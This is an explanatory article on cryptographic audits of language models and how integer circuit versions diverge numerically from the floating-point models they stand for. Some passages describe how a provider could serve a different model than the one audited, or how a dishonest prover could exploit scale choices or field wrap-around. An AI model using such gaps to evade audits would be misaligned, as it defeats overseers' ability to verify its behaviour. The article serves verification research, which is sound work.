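# How cryptographically audited neural networks differ from the floating-point models they stand for

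## What does a cryptographic audit prove, and about which model?

A cryptographic audit of a neural network lets an outside party check a claim about the network, such as its score on a safety test, without receiving the weights, the trained numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Developers guard weights as trade secrets, but regulators and customers want more than the developer's word. Such an audit can use zero-knowledge proofs, secure multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption. These methods compute on whole numbers or on encrypted approximations, while developers normally run their networks in floating-point arithmetic, the computer's form of scientific notation, so the cryptographic protocol usually evaluates a converted copy of the network.

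Suppose a developer wants to show that its language model refuses a thousand dangerous requests. It publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that binds the developer to one set of weights. It then sends an auditor the thousand answers, with a proof that the committed model produced them. The auditor checks the proof and counts the refusals. But the developer's customers use a different version of the model, which runs in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format common on AI chips. The proof doesn't show how closely the two versions agree.

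In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which language model produced a reply. One motive, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), is that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one users get. But the proof covers an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the team started from a third party's four-bit compression of it. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs with the integer model's top choices, and none matched at every position. A single differing token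 is enough to spoil the match for a whole reply, and Ticong notes that the result is no evidence of a swapped model. Still, a provider that had generated those replies in the ordinary way could not have proved, for any of them, that the integer model would have chosen every token.

### Three ways to compute without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, write the statement as $y = f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $w$ the hidden weights. In their design the commitment to $w$ is a cryptographic hash, which nobody can feasibly match with different data. Software translates $f$ into a system of polynomial equations that has a solution exactly when $y = f(x; w)$, and the prover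 uses the secret weights to generate a short proof that it knows a solution. A prover with realistic computing power cannot produce a valid proof for a wrong $y$. Answers whose proofs share a commitment were computed with the same weights. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call the extension to a whole test set "verifiable testing", in which the proof shows that a reported metric follows from the committed model, the declared data and a specified evaluation protocol.

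Secure multiparty computation divides the work among several computers so that none has access to the private data. In a common design, each secret number $v$ is split into two random-looking shares, $r$ and $v - r$, and each of two computers holds one. To add two secrets, each computer adds the shares it has. To multiply them, the computers must exchange messages. A developer can thus supply the weights and an auditor the prompts, and both learn only the answers. Many protocols are secure only if the participants follow the rules. Protecting against participants who cheat can require far more communication, and Kang and colleagues cite up to 550 gigabytes per example on toy datasets. Less demanding checks give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds verification on top of private inference. *Show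 Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as planting sentinel inputs at random positions, which catch deviations only with some probability.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. An auditor could encrypt its test prompts, have the developer run the network on the encrypted prompts, and decrypt the answers, so the developer never learns what the test contained. In the schemes that suit neural networks, a ciphertext consists of polynomials with large integer coefficients, and adding or multiplying ciphertexts adds or multiplies the numbers they encrypt. Homomorphic encryption does not establish which network the developer ran, so Peng and colleagues rate its verification capability as "none". An audit that relies on it also needs a proof or some other check.

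All of these protocols handle addition and multiplication well. They work in a finite field, which is the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with arithmetic that wraps around at $p$, or, as is common in multiparty computation, in a ring that wraps around at a power of two. Sums of products are exact in either, as long as no total is large enough to wrap. Division in a field, however, can give a result that is useless to a neural network. When $p = 17$, seven divided by two is 12, because $2 \times 12 = 24$, which wraps around to 7, but the network needs 3.5 or a nearby rounded value. Rounding a number requires its digits, which are not directly available from a field element, so the prover has to supply the bits as extra secret values and show that each is 0 or 1 and that together they add up to the number. Floating-point arithmetic requires this kind of work constantly, since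 even one addition involves comparing two exponents, shifting one operand, adding, and rounding. Exponentials are not polynomials, so a protocol has to approximate them with a polynomial or read them from a lookup table, a fixed list of permitted input and output pairs.

In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) find that simulating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower than proving a suitably converted model. They expect similar difficulties in multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption, which also tend to represent computations over fields or polynomial rings. Conversion is therefore almost unavoidable for finishing a proof in reasonable time, though later work has looked for ways around it.

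### What a transformer computes, and in which numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a proof system for language models, uses Qwen2.5-32B as its running example, an open model with 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each layer mostly computes matrix products, which are weighted sums of a vector's entries, with a few other kinds of steps between them. Attention scores each token against the tokens before it, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. An activation function, usually GELU or SiLU, transforms the values nonlinearly in the layer's second half. Normalization, using layer normalization or the simpler RMSNorm, keeps the vectors at a similar scale. After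 the last layer, one more matrix product gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, the score used to choose the next token.

| Step | Formula | What a field or ring does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | $\sum_j w_{ij} x_j$ | Only the rounding afterwards |
| Softmax | $e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ | Exponential, division |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$, with $\Phi$ the normal distribution function | $\Phi$ |
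| SiLU | $x / (1 + e^{-x})$ | Exponential, division |
| Layer normalization | $g_i (x_i - \mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon} + b_i$ | Square root, division |
| RMSNorm | $g_i x_i / \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}$ | Square root, division |

In the normalization formulas, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned constants, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The model can pick the token with the highest logit every time, a rule that Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and most of the field call greedy, or it can convert the logits to probabilities and draw a token at random. Kang and colleagues ended their circuit for an image classifier at the logits to avoid proving the final softmax. A language model's circuit can't leave out the softmax inside attention, because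 every later layer depends on it.

Floating-point formats store a number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but cuts the fraction to 7, and the two usual FP8 formats have either 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, or 5 and 2. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. In BF16 it is 1/128 between 1 and 2, and 4 between 512 and 1,024. The cryptographic protocols mostly use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1/256, the integer 384 stands for 1.5, and the gap between neighbouring values is always 1/256. Fixed point at that scale is finer than BF16 for values above 1 but coarser for small ones. It rounds 0.001 to zero, while BF16 would store 0.001 to within half a percent.

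### The original model, the circuit model and the served system

Yoon and colleagues write $M$ for the original model, the trained network in its usual arithmetic, and $M_Q$ for the circuit model, the version that the proof system evaluates. Converting $M$ to $M_Q$ rounds the weights and also fixes the scaling rules, the ranges of the approximations, the lookup tables and every public constant, so two conversions of the same network can behave differently. The prover then shows that it holds a circuit model for which $M_Q(x) = y$.

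$M$ does not occur in that statement. Solberg writes that the proof concerns the integer function and that the BF16 checkpoint from which the conversion started "plays no role in it". Two original models can have slightly different weights that round to the same integers. Under the same tables and scales, they yield the same $M_Q$, the same commitment and equally valid proofs, although their own outputs may differ. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a proof about $M_Q$ which of them the developer trained. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) acknowledges this separation by using the name ZK-DeepSeek for its translation of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, into a form that its proof system can handle.

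If a model's weights are open, an auditor can check where $M_Q$ came from. Solberg's conversion is a deterministic program, so anyone with the public checkpoint can rerun it and compare the commitments. Solberg also requires the verifier to get the commitment, and a digest of the tables and constants, from a registry rather than from the server, because a server that supplied the digest could choose its own tables. If the weights are closed, the auditor cannot rerun the conversion, and even the claim that $M_Q$ was made from the developer's BF16 checkpoint needs separate evidence. That evidence would not show whether the two models behave alike.

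The served system is distinct from both the audited network and the floating-point original. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider would have to commit to in order to specify that system, including the deployed weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts that the provider adds to a user's request, and the rule for sampling tokens. A provider can run the right weights with a cheaper system prompt or a truncated context, and users may not be able to tell from the visible text. Song objects to conventional zero-knowledge systems because their integer model "is not what runs". Song is promoting an alternative that checks the floating-point run itself, and so has a reason to press the objection. But Solberg, whose system proves an integer model, accepts the same premise. Solberg's remedy is to require the server to serve the integer function.

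All of this can happen without bad faith, but a difference between the tested program and the served one also makes deliberate deception possible. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran one way under test and another on the road. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes being able to show which version of a model is running as a foundation for transparency, since evaluation results may no longer hold for a modified version. Before telling customers anything, the auditor with the thousand refusals also needs to know that $M$ would have refused where $M_Q$ did and that the served system behaves like $M$.

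### How to define the gap

For the first of those facts Yoon and colleagues give a formal measure, the fidelity error:

$$\delta_d(M, Q; \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,d(M(x), M_Q(x))\,\right]$$

To compare the two models, we draw many prompts $x$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, run both models on each, and average the discrepancy $d$ between their outputs. A conversion's designer tries to make the proof as small as possible while keeping this average below some threshold $\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ requires a judgement about how much discrepancy is acceptable for a given use, and a value that suits a translation service may be far too loose for a refusal test.

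The choice of $d$ matters as much. Yoon and colleagues distinguish a numerical level (errors in a layer's values or in the logits), a distributional level (KL divergence between next-token probabilities, or agreement on the top-ranked tokens) and a task level (perplexity, accuracy or another score). Two models can be close by one of these measures and differ by another. Suppose that, for a vocabulary of three tokens, $M$ assigns the logits 2.10, 2.08 and 0.50, and $M_Q$ assigns 2.09, 2.11 and 0.50. The largest logit error is only 0.03 and the KL divergence is about 0.0002, but under greedy decoding $M$ picks the first token and $M_Q$ the second, so their texts differ from that position on. Task scores can also hide differences, because two models may answer the same share of questions correctly while failing on different ones.

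Because $\delta_d$ is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, a small value for encyclopedia articles may not carry over to prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, and one refusal lost in ten thousand prompts barely changes it. The formula is also undefined for some prompts. A proof system must fix its scales and tables before the prompt arrives, and in Solberg's system an intermediate value outside its permitted range leaves the integer function undefined, so an honest prover has to abort.

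The discrepancy has several sources. Converting the model to integers rounds its values, and each multiplication that needs rescaling rounds them again. Kang and colleagues accepted a slight loss of accuracy from coarser scale factors because the proofs then needed much less computation. Replacing softmax, the activation functions and normalization with tables or polynomials adds further errors. Some designs in secure computation use substitutes so crude that the developer has to train the network further to recover its accuracy, which gives $M_Q$ different weights as well as different arithmetic. The original model is also a source, because its floating-point results vary with the GPU program, the batch of requests and the order of summation. $M(x)$ is therefore not strictly a single value, and a measured gap between $M$ and $M_Q$ means little until someone has also compared two ordinary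 runs of $M$.

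## How does fixed-point arithmetic change a network's results?

The integer sums in a matrix product are exact, but the rounding before and after them changes the layer's result.

### One linear layer, step by step

A conversion starts by choosing a scale, the real number that one integer step stands for. In the basic method that Yoon and colleagues describe, a tensor $X$ (an array of weights, or of activations, the values that pass between layers) has the scale

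$$s = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per integer. With $b = 8$, the entry of largest magnitude becomes 127 or −127. The converter divides every entry by $s$, rounds to the nearest integer and clips whatever falls outside the range. The layer then multiplies integer weights by integer activations and adds the products in a wider integer $A$, the accumulator. If weights have the scale $s_w$ and activations $s_x$, the accumulator stands for the real number $s_w s_x A$. The last step, rescaling, expresses that number on the output's scale $s_y$:

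$$q_y = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{s_w s_x}{s_y}\,A\right).$$

As Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle (2025) point out in *SoK*, each multiplication doubles the number of fractional bits, so repeated products soon overflow without rescaling.

Suppose a dot product of three terms has an exact value of 0.2836. The circuit stores activations as signed 12-bit integers, which reach 2,047, and the largest activation in the tensor is 6. The formula gives a scale of 6/2,047, or about 0.0029, which rounds up to the next power of two, 1/256, or 8 fractional bits. The weights also use a scale of 1/256.

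| Weight | Activation | Exact product | Weight as integer | Activation at 1/256 | Activation at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.3810 | 77 | 325 | 5 |
| −0.72 | 0.45 | −0.3240 | −184 | 115 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 2.06 | 0.2266 | 28 | 527 | 8 |

With inputs and weights at a scale of 1/256, the integer products are 25,025, −21,160 and 14,756. Their sum is 18,621, at a scale of 1/65,536. Dividing by 256 gives 72.74, which rounds to 73. The layer's result is therefore 73/256, or 0.2852, which is about half a percent too high.

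Now suppose that another token in the same tensor has an activation of 500. The three activations in the table have not changed, and the calculation does not use the 500, but they share a scale with it. The formula now gives 500/2,047, or about 0.244, so the scale becomes 1/4. On that scale 0.45 becomes 0.5 and 2.06 becomes 2. The products add up to 241, on a scale of 1/1,024. If the output keeps its scale of 1/256, rescaling gives 60, which stands for 0.2344 and is 17% too low.

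Solberg reports outliers of this kind in the first position of a prompt, where some tokens have far larger activations than any token of ordinary text. One remedy is to rotate the vectors before rounding. Solberg's converter does this by multiplying them by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, which it folds into the neighbouring weights. In exact arithmetic the network still computes the same function, but an outlier's size is spread over many entries, so the scale can be finer.

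### Which scale, and who fixes it

A simpler remedy is to use more scales. If every token's row of activations has its own scale, an activation of 500 coarsens only its own row. Weights can likewise have one scale per output channel. There is a restriction, which the algebra makes plain. If row $m$ of the activations has the scale $s_m$ and column $n$ of the weights has the scale $r_n$, then

$$\sum_t (s_m a_{mt})(r_n b_{tn}) = s_m r_n \sum_t a_{mt} b_{tn}.$$

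Both scales factor out of the sum, and the sum of integers stays exact. If a scale varied with $t$, it could not be factored out, and the layer would have to rescale each product before adding it. Separate scales matter more for activations than for weights, since Yoon and colleagues find that activations are much more sensitive to low precision.

With power-of-two scales, rescaling is a shift by a whole number of bits, but the scale can be almost twice as coarse as the formula requires, which wastes up to one bit. Some proof systems use a ratio of two integers instead.

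A converter can fix the scales in advance from sample text (static calibration), or the network can compute them from the values that each prompt produces, so that they always fit that prompt (dynamic calibration). For static calibration, Yoon and colleagues by default use the largest magnitude over eight fixed passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their framework can also use a percentile, which ignores the rarest values. This makes the scale finer, but more values need clipping.

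Static rules still suit proof systems better, because the prover and verifier need one set of equations that does not depend on the prompt. Yoon and colleagues call this requirement static compilability. A dynamic scale adds work, since the prover must show that it found the true maximum. Solberg's system chooses a scale for each row at run time, but it uses a fixed rule to pick from a short list of powers of two. The prover shows that every entry in the row fits at the chosen scale and that at least one entry would not fit at the next finer one. Without the second check, a dishonest prover could choose a coarser scale than necessary and change the output.

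Static scales can waste precision in ways that are hard to notice. In Solberg's conversion of the Qwen3 models, a single constant sets the combined scale of queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. The attention head with the widest range of scores determines that constant, so the other heads have range to spare. The simplest way of dividing the spare range between queries and keys left the keys with about 2 of their 8 bits in most layers. Solberg then used calibration data to divide it separately for each group of heads. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and this change removed 53% of the perplexity gap between the integer version and the BF16 original for one Qwen3 model and 23% for another, without changing the computation needed for the proof.

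The rounding rule is another choice. Rahimi and Khalaj (2025), in *Range-Arithmetic*, write rounding to the nearest integer after a product with $f$ surplus bits as

$$\mathfrak{R}(x) = \frac{x + 2^{f-1} - \left((x + 2^{f-1}) \bmod 2^f\right)}{2^f}.$$

For $x = 18{,}621$ and $f = 8$ this adds 128, subtracts the remainder 61 and divides by 256, which gives 73. Flooring leaves out the added half and gives 72, and flooring each of the three products separately gives 97 − 83 + 57 = 71. An error this small hardly matters, but flooring always rounds down, by half a unit on average. In a dot product with 5,120 terms, flooring every product would lower the total by about 2,560 units, which is 10 at a scale of 1/256. Errors from rounding to nearest have both signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 20 units over the same number of terms. Rescaling once, after the whole sum, is better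 still.

### When a value leaves its range

Suppose an activation of 12 reaches the 12-bit layer with scale 1/256. It would be represented by the integer 3,072, but the largest available is 2,047. If the layer clips, it stores 2,047, which stands for just under 8. If the integer overflows instead, it wraps around to −1,024, and the activation becomes −4. A system can also stop, leaving no output to audit.

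Solberg's system mixes these policies. It clips queries, keys, values and the running sum that connects the layers, but the prover aborts on other out-of-range values, such as an input to the SiLU activation function that exceeds its table. Because the calibration text is only 1,024 tokens of an English technical document, Solberg also runs every token in the vocabulary through the first position of a prompt and widens the ranges until none causes a failure. For Qwen3-32B, this extra pass lowered the precision of the running sum from 10 fractional bits to 8, so a few unusual tokens made the sum four times coarser for every prompt.

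For the auditor with a thousand dangerous requests, clipping is harder to spot than an abort. The proof stays valid and the model returns an answer, though perhaps not the one the original model would have given. An abort leaves a missing result, and the auditor can ask how many there were. If the weights are open, anyone can rerun the integer model to confirm that an abort was genuine. Prompts written to defeat safeguards often contain strings unlike ordinary prose, so scales calibrated on an encyclopedia or a technical document are less certain to fit them.

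### Sums that wrap around

A finite field also limits how large values can get. Solberg uses the prime $p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, about 2.13 billion, so that each number fits in one machine word. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most $127^2$, just under $2^{14}$, so a dot product with $2^{15}$ such terms can reach about $2^{29}$, roughly a quarter of $p$. With signed 16-bit integers, a single product can be almost $2^{30}$, and the sum of two can exceed $p$.

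When a total passes $p$ and wraps around, the remainder still satisfies all the equations, so an honest prover would produce a valid proof of a meaningless output.

Wrap-around also gives a dishonest prover an opening when the true total is small. Consider again the rescaling of 18,621. To show that $c$ is the correctly rounded quotient, the prover shows that

$$r = 18{,}621 + 128 - 256c$$

lies between 0 and 255. Among the whole numbers only $c = 73$ works, with $r = 61$. Modulo $p$, however, $c = -8{,}322{,}999$ works too, because $r$ is then $p + 60$, which wraps around to 60. The false output stands for about −32,500 instead of 0.285, and it satisfies the equation just as well. A second range check closes the gap. For a division by 256, Solberg's system requires $c$ to lie within about 4.2 million of zero, which rules out the false value. Solberg attaches bounds of this kind to every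 equation, so that each holds modulo $p$ exactly when it holds for ordinary integers.

These bounds can add rounding errors. In a long prompt, the attention step adds up contributions from many thousands of tokens. To stay below $2^{29}$, Solberg's system splits that sum into blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block's total separately. Two earlier proof systems for language models, zkLLM and zkGPT, avoid the problem by using much larger primes, so that any intermediate value fits into one field element, but arithmetic on such large elements is slower.

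The rings used in secure computation impose the same limit on the size of values. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) moves the softmax and GELU calculations of a two-party protocol from a 64-bit ring with 18 fractional bits to a 32-bit ring with 12, which reduces communication. When the paper tested an earlier system's higher-degree polynomials in the smaller ring, GELU suffered destructive overflow above 10 fractional bits of precision, because high powers of a number can exceed the ring's range even when the number itself fits.

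### Rounding a number that nobody holds

Rescaling is awkward in secure computation, because neither computer has the number that they need to round. Exact methods exist, but according to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues they require work on individual bits and several rounds of messages. In the cheap alternative, each computer truncates its own share and sends nothing. Let the ring wrap around at $2^\ell$, and let the shares $x_0$ and $x_1$ add up to $x$ in the ring. To remove $f$ bits, the two computers calculate

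$$x_0' = \left\lfloor x_0 / 2^f \right\rfloor, \qquad x_1' = 2^\ell - \left\lfloor (2^\ell - x_1)/2^f \right\rfloor.$$

*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) states the guarantee for this method. If $|x| < 2^{\ell_x}$ for some $\ell_x < \ell - 1$, the new shares add up to $\lfloor x/2^f \rfloor$ with an error of at most one unit, except with probability at most

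$$2^{\ell_x + 1 - \ell}.$$

In the exceptional case the result is far off, as in a toy ring with $\ell = 20$, which wraps around at 1,048,576. Let $x$ be 18,621 again, and let the random first share be 700,000. The second share is then 367,197, and the sum of the two wraps around once to give 18,621. Truncating the shares separately by 8 bits gives 2,734 and −2,661, which add up to 73, one unit above the floor of 72. If the first share is instead 10,000, the second is 8,621 and their sum does not wrap. The truncated shares are then 39 and −4,062, which add up to −4,023. That represents −15.7 instead of 0.28.

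For a positive $x$, the method fails when the first share is no larger than $x$, which has a 1.8% chance of happening here. *CrypTen* (2021), a framework for secure machine learning, gives the same ratio, the encoded value divided by the size of the ring, as the failure probability of its own truncation method with any number of computers. Using a larger ring or fewer fractional bits makes failures rarer, but each fractional bit removed makes ordinary rounding coarser. In a 64-bit ring with 26 fractional bits, *Spin* (2024) puts the failure probability after one multiplication as high as $2^{-11}$, about one in 2,000.

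According to Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues, the developers of Piranha, a framework for secure machine learning, recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring after experiments that had not sampled random values, so truncation failures never showed up. Later tests by another team pointed to about 15 bits. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* reports that the recommended precision settings in many published systems are wrong and lead to extremely low accuracy, mostly because of simplified implementations. A simulation without genuine random shares may therefore greatly underestimate the fidelity gap.

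Even rare failures add up. *Adam in Private* (2021) gives the chance of at least one large error in $\tau$ truncations as

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{\ell_x - \ell}\right)^\tau,$$

in the notation used here. The linear layers of Qwen2.5-32B produce about 4.65 million outputs per token. Suppose a protocol truncated every one of them by the cheap method, in a 64-bit ring with 15 fractional bits, and the typical output had a magnitude of 1. There would be one large error about every 3,700 tokens. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each would contain some 27 of them. This is only a rough estimate, since the rate rises and falls with the size of the outputs, but it suggests that a method which is adequate for a small classifier may not be adequate for auditing a language model.

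The damage from a single failure depends on where it occurs. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes a training run with more than 7 billion secure multiplications, enough for failures to become a practical problem. A wrong value entering the activation function did little harm because the function returned it to a reasonable range, but a wrong value in the weights was unrecoverable. GELU and SiLU give less protection than that function because they pass large positive inputs through almost unchanged. The paper's remedy was to truncate once per dot product instead of once per multiplication, which the estimate for Qwen2.5-32B already assumes.

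Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe safer truncation protocols that need only one spare bit in the ring but require more messages. They also assign different truncation methods to different layers. With 32-bit shares, this mixture matched the floating-point accuracy of VGG-16, an image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites a protocol that also needs one spare bit, so it can work with a 31-bit prime.

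### Noise in encrypted numbers

CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme widely used for neural networks, has a scale too, usually written $\Delta$. It encodes a real number $z$ as an integer close to $\Delta z$, and encryption adds a small random error $e$, without which the scheme would not be secure. Decryption returns $z + e/\Delta$. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives

$$(\Delta z_1 + e_1)(\Delta z_2 + e_2) = \Delta^2 z_1 z_2 + \Delta(z_1 e_2 + z_2 e_1) + e_1 e_2,$$

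and rescaling divides this by $\Delta$. The new error is roughly $z_1 e_2 + z_2 e_1$, plus some noise from the rescaling itself. Large activations therefore amplify the noise of whatever they multiply. In the forum post *Understanding CKKS precision limits for large magnitude values*, a user of the OpenFHE encryption library reports errors of about 0.0001 after encrypting and decrypting large numbers, with no computation in between. That is one person's observation on unusually large inputs, and it does not indicate how much error a whole network accumulates.

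Noise builds up in every homomorphic scheme. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, explain that noise beyond a certain threshold prevents correct decryption, and that a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping resets it. In schemes for exact integers, decryption removes any noise below the threshold and gives the exact answer. In CKKS, the noise remains in the last digits of the answer. Bootstrapping a CKKS ciphertext allows further multiplications, but it does not restore the lost digits and adds its own approximation error.

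Because the noise is random, an auditor who encrypts the same prompt twice can get slightly different logits. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may output a different one each time.

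## What do secure computation and homomorphic encryption put in place of softmax, GELU and layer normalization?

A protocol built on addition and multiplication has to round a network's values and also replace softmax, GELU and layer normalization with functions it can evaluate. These three steps take most of the running time. In *MPCFormer*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2022) timed BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 that classifies text, on CrypTen. A 512-token input took 59 seconds, compared with less than one second without secure computation. Softmax took 40 of those seconds, GELU 11 and the matrix products 7.5. In CrypTen, a secure multiplication takes one round of messages but a comparison takes seven, and softmax needs many comparisons to find the largest score.

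Designers can save much of that time by using a cruder substitute. Some substitutes follow the original curve closely, while others differ so much that designers must train the network to work with them.

### Piecewise polynomials

GELU is almost zero for very negative inputs and almost equal to its input for large positive ones, so only the middle of the curve needs a polynomial. In their survey of private inference, Li, Zhou and colleagues give the version used in BOLT, a two-party system:

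$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) \approx \begin{cases} x & x > 2.7 \\ \sum_{i=0}^{4} a_i |x|^i + 0.5x & |x| \le 2.7 \\ 0 & x < -2.7 \end{cases}$$

The polynomial can use $|x|$ because $\mathrm{GELU}(x) - x/2$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so one set of coefficients covers both sides. PUMA, which runs on three computers, and BumbleBee, which runs on two, instead use a cubic polynomial from −4 or −5 to about −2, and a degree-six polynomial from there to about 3.

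$x$ is hidden from the computers, so they can't determine which piece applies. They usually compute the comparisons as secret bits, evaluate all the pieces, and use the bits to keep one result. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the bits to select the coefficients first, then evaluates only one polynomial.

BOLT's approximation of GELU is least accurate near the points where its pieces meet. For an input just above 2.7, it returns 2.70, while GELU returns 2.69. This error of about 0.009 is nearly ten times the one the survey lists for BOLT's GELU, so the listed figure is presumably an average.

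For the exponential in softmax, many systems rely on

$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{2^n}\right)^{2^n},$$

which takes one division by a constant, one addition and $n$ squarings. They first subtract the largest score from all the others, so $x$ is never positive. PUMA uses $n = 5$, BumbleBee $n = 6$ and CrypTen $n = 8$. With $n = 5$, the formula gives 0.362 at −1, where the true value is 0.368. At −4 it gives 0.0139 instead of 0.0183, which is about a quarter too small. Tokens with low scores therefore get less attention than in the original model, though their share was small to begin with.

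PUMA returns zero for inputs below −14 and BumbleBee for inputs below −13. This clipping is essential because the bracket falls below −1 for very negative $x$, and raising it to an even power then gives a huge positive number. At $x = -80$ and $n = 5$, the unclipped formula gives $(-1.5)^{32}$, or about 431,000, while the true exponential is practically zero.

BOLT uses a more accurate method. It writes $x$ as $-z \ln 2 + p$, with $z$ a whole number and $p$ between $-\ln 2$ and 0. Then $e^x$ is $e^p$ divided by $2^z$, which takes only a shift, and a quadratic suffices for $e^p$ on such a short interval:

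$$e^p \approx 0.3585\,(p + 1.353)^2 + 0.344.$$

For $x = -3$, $z$ is 4 and $p$ is −0.227. The quadratic gives 0.798, and dividing by 16 gives 0.0499, compared with a true value of 0.0498. The relative error stays this small for much more negative inputs, because the shift scales the error and the value by the same factor.

Cheaper polynomials are possible if the designer knows which inputs to expect. In Nimbus, Li, Yang and colleagues choose the polynomial $f'$ that minimizes

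$$\int p(x)\left[f(x) - f'(x)\right]^2 dx,$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the inputs that reach the function $f$ on sample text. In the fourth layer of BERT-base, GELU's inputs cluster around −3 and fewer than 10% are above zero. Nimbus therefore uses a single quadratic between roughly −2.1 and 0.2, zero below that and $x$ above it, with slightly different breakpoints in each layer. For an input of 0.75 it returns 0.75, but GELU would give 0.58. The exponential is zero below about −4. Suppose that one of 128 tokens has the top score and the other 127 are each 4.5 lower. Softmax gives the top token 41% of the attention, while Nimbus gives it all of it.

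Errors of this size hardly affect BERT's test scores because such inputs are rare in the test texts. But $p(x)$ was estimated from only 512 tokens of the task's training data, so the fit may not suit an auditor's prompts.

### Polynomials that hold only on an interval

CKKS, the homomorphic scheme for approximate numbers, has no comparison operation. A server that computes only on ciphertexts cannot test whether $x$ is above 2.7, unless it approximates the test with yet another polynomial. Some homomorphic systems therefore use a single polynomial for the whole expected range. One that Li, Zhou and colleagues describe, by Rovida and a co-author, runs the very small model BERT-Tiny and replaces $e^x$ with the first seven terms of its power series:

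$$e^x \approx 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \dots + \frac{x^6}{720}.$$

| $x$ | $e^x$ | Seven terms |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3679 | 0.3681 |
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 2.16 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 847 |

The approximation is very accurate at −1 but useless at −4, where it would give a low-scoring token more weight than a token with a score of 0. For the division in softmax, the same system uses a degree-119 polynomial built from Chebyshev polynomials. These stay between −1 and 1 as long as their input does, but if the scaled input reaches 1.1, the highest-degree one is about $4 \times 10^{22}$.

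When an input leaves the interval, the server cannot clip it or abort because it sees only ciphertexts, so the next layer receives whatever the polynomial returned. An auditor who decrypts logits in the billions will notice the error, but an input only slightly outside the interval can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

In secure computation, the error in CrypTen's GELU also grows quickly as the input range widens, because CrypTen too uses a low-order power series with no clipping. *SecFormer* (2024) reports that CrypTen's GELU has a mean error of 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1, about 30,000 between −5 and 5, and about 7.5 million between −10 and 10.

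Hybrid systems switch protocols inside each layer. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computes the matrix products in CKKS, then converts the results to secret shares for softmax, GELU and layer normalization, because secret-shared values can be compared. The conversions add communication, but the system no longer needs one polynomial to cover every input.

### Division and square roots by repeated multiplication

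To divide by $d$, a protocol can start from a guess $y$ for $1/d$ and repeat the step

$$y \leftarrow y\,(2 - d y).$$

Let $r = 1 - dy$ be the relative error of the guess. One step replaces $r$ with $r^2$, so an error of 10% becomes 1%, then 0.01%. If $|r| > 1$, squaring makes the error grow, so the method works only when the starting guess is between 0 and $2/d$.

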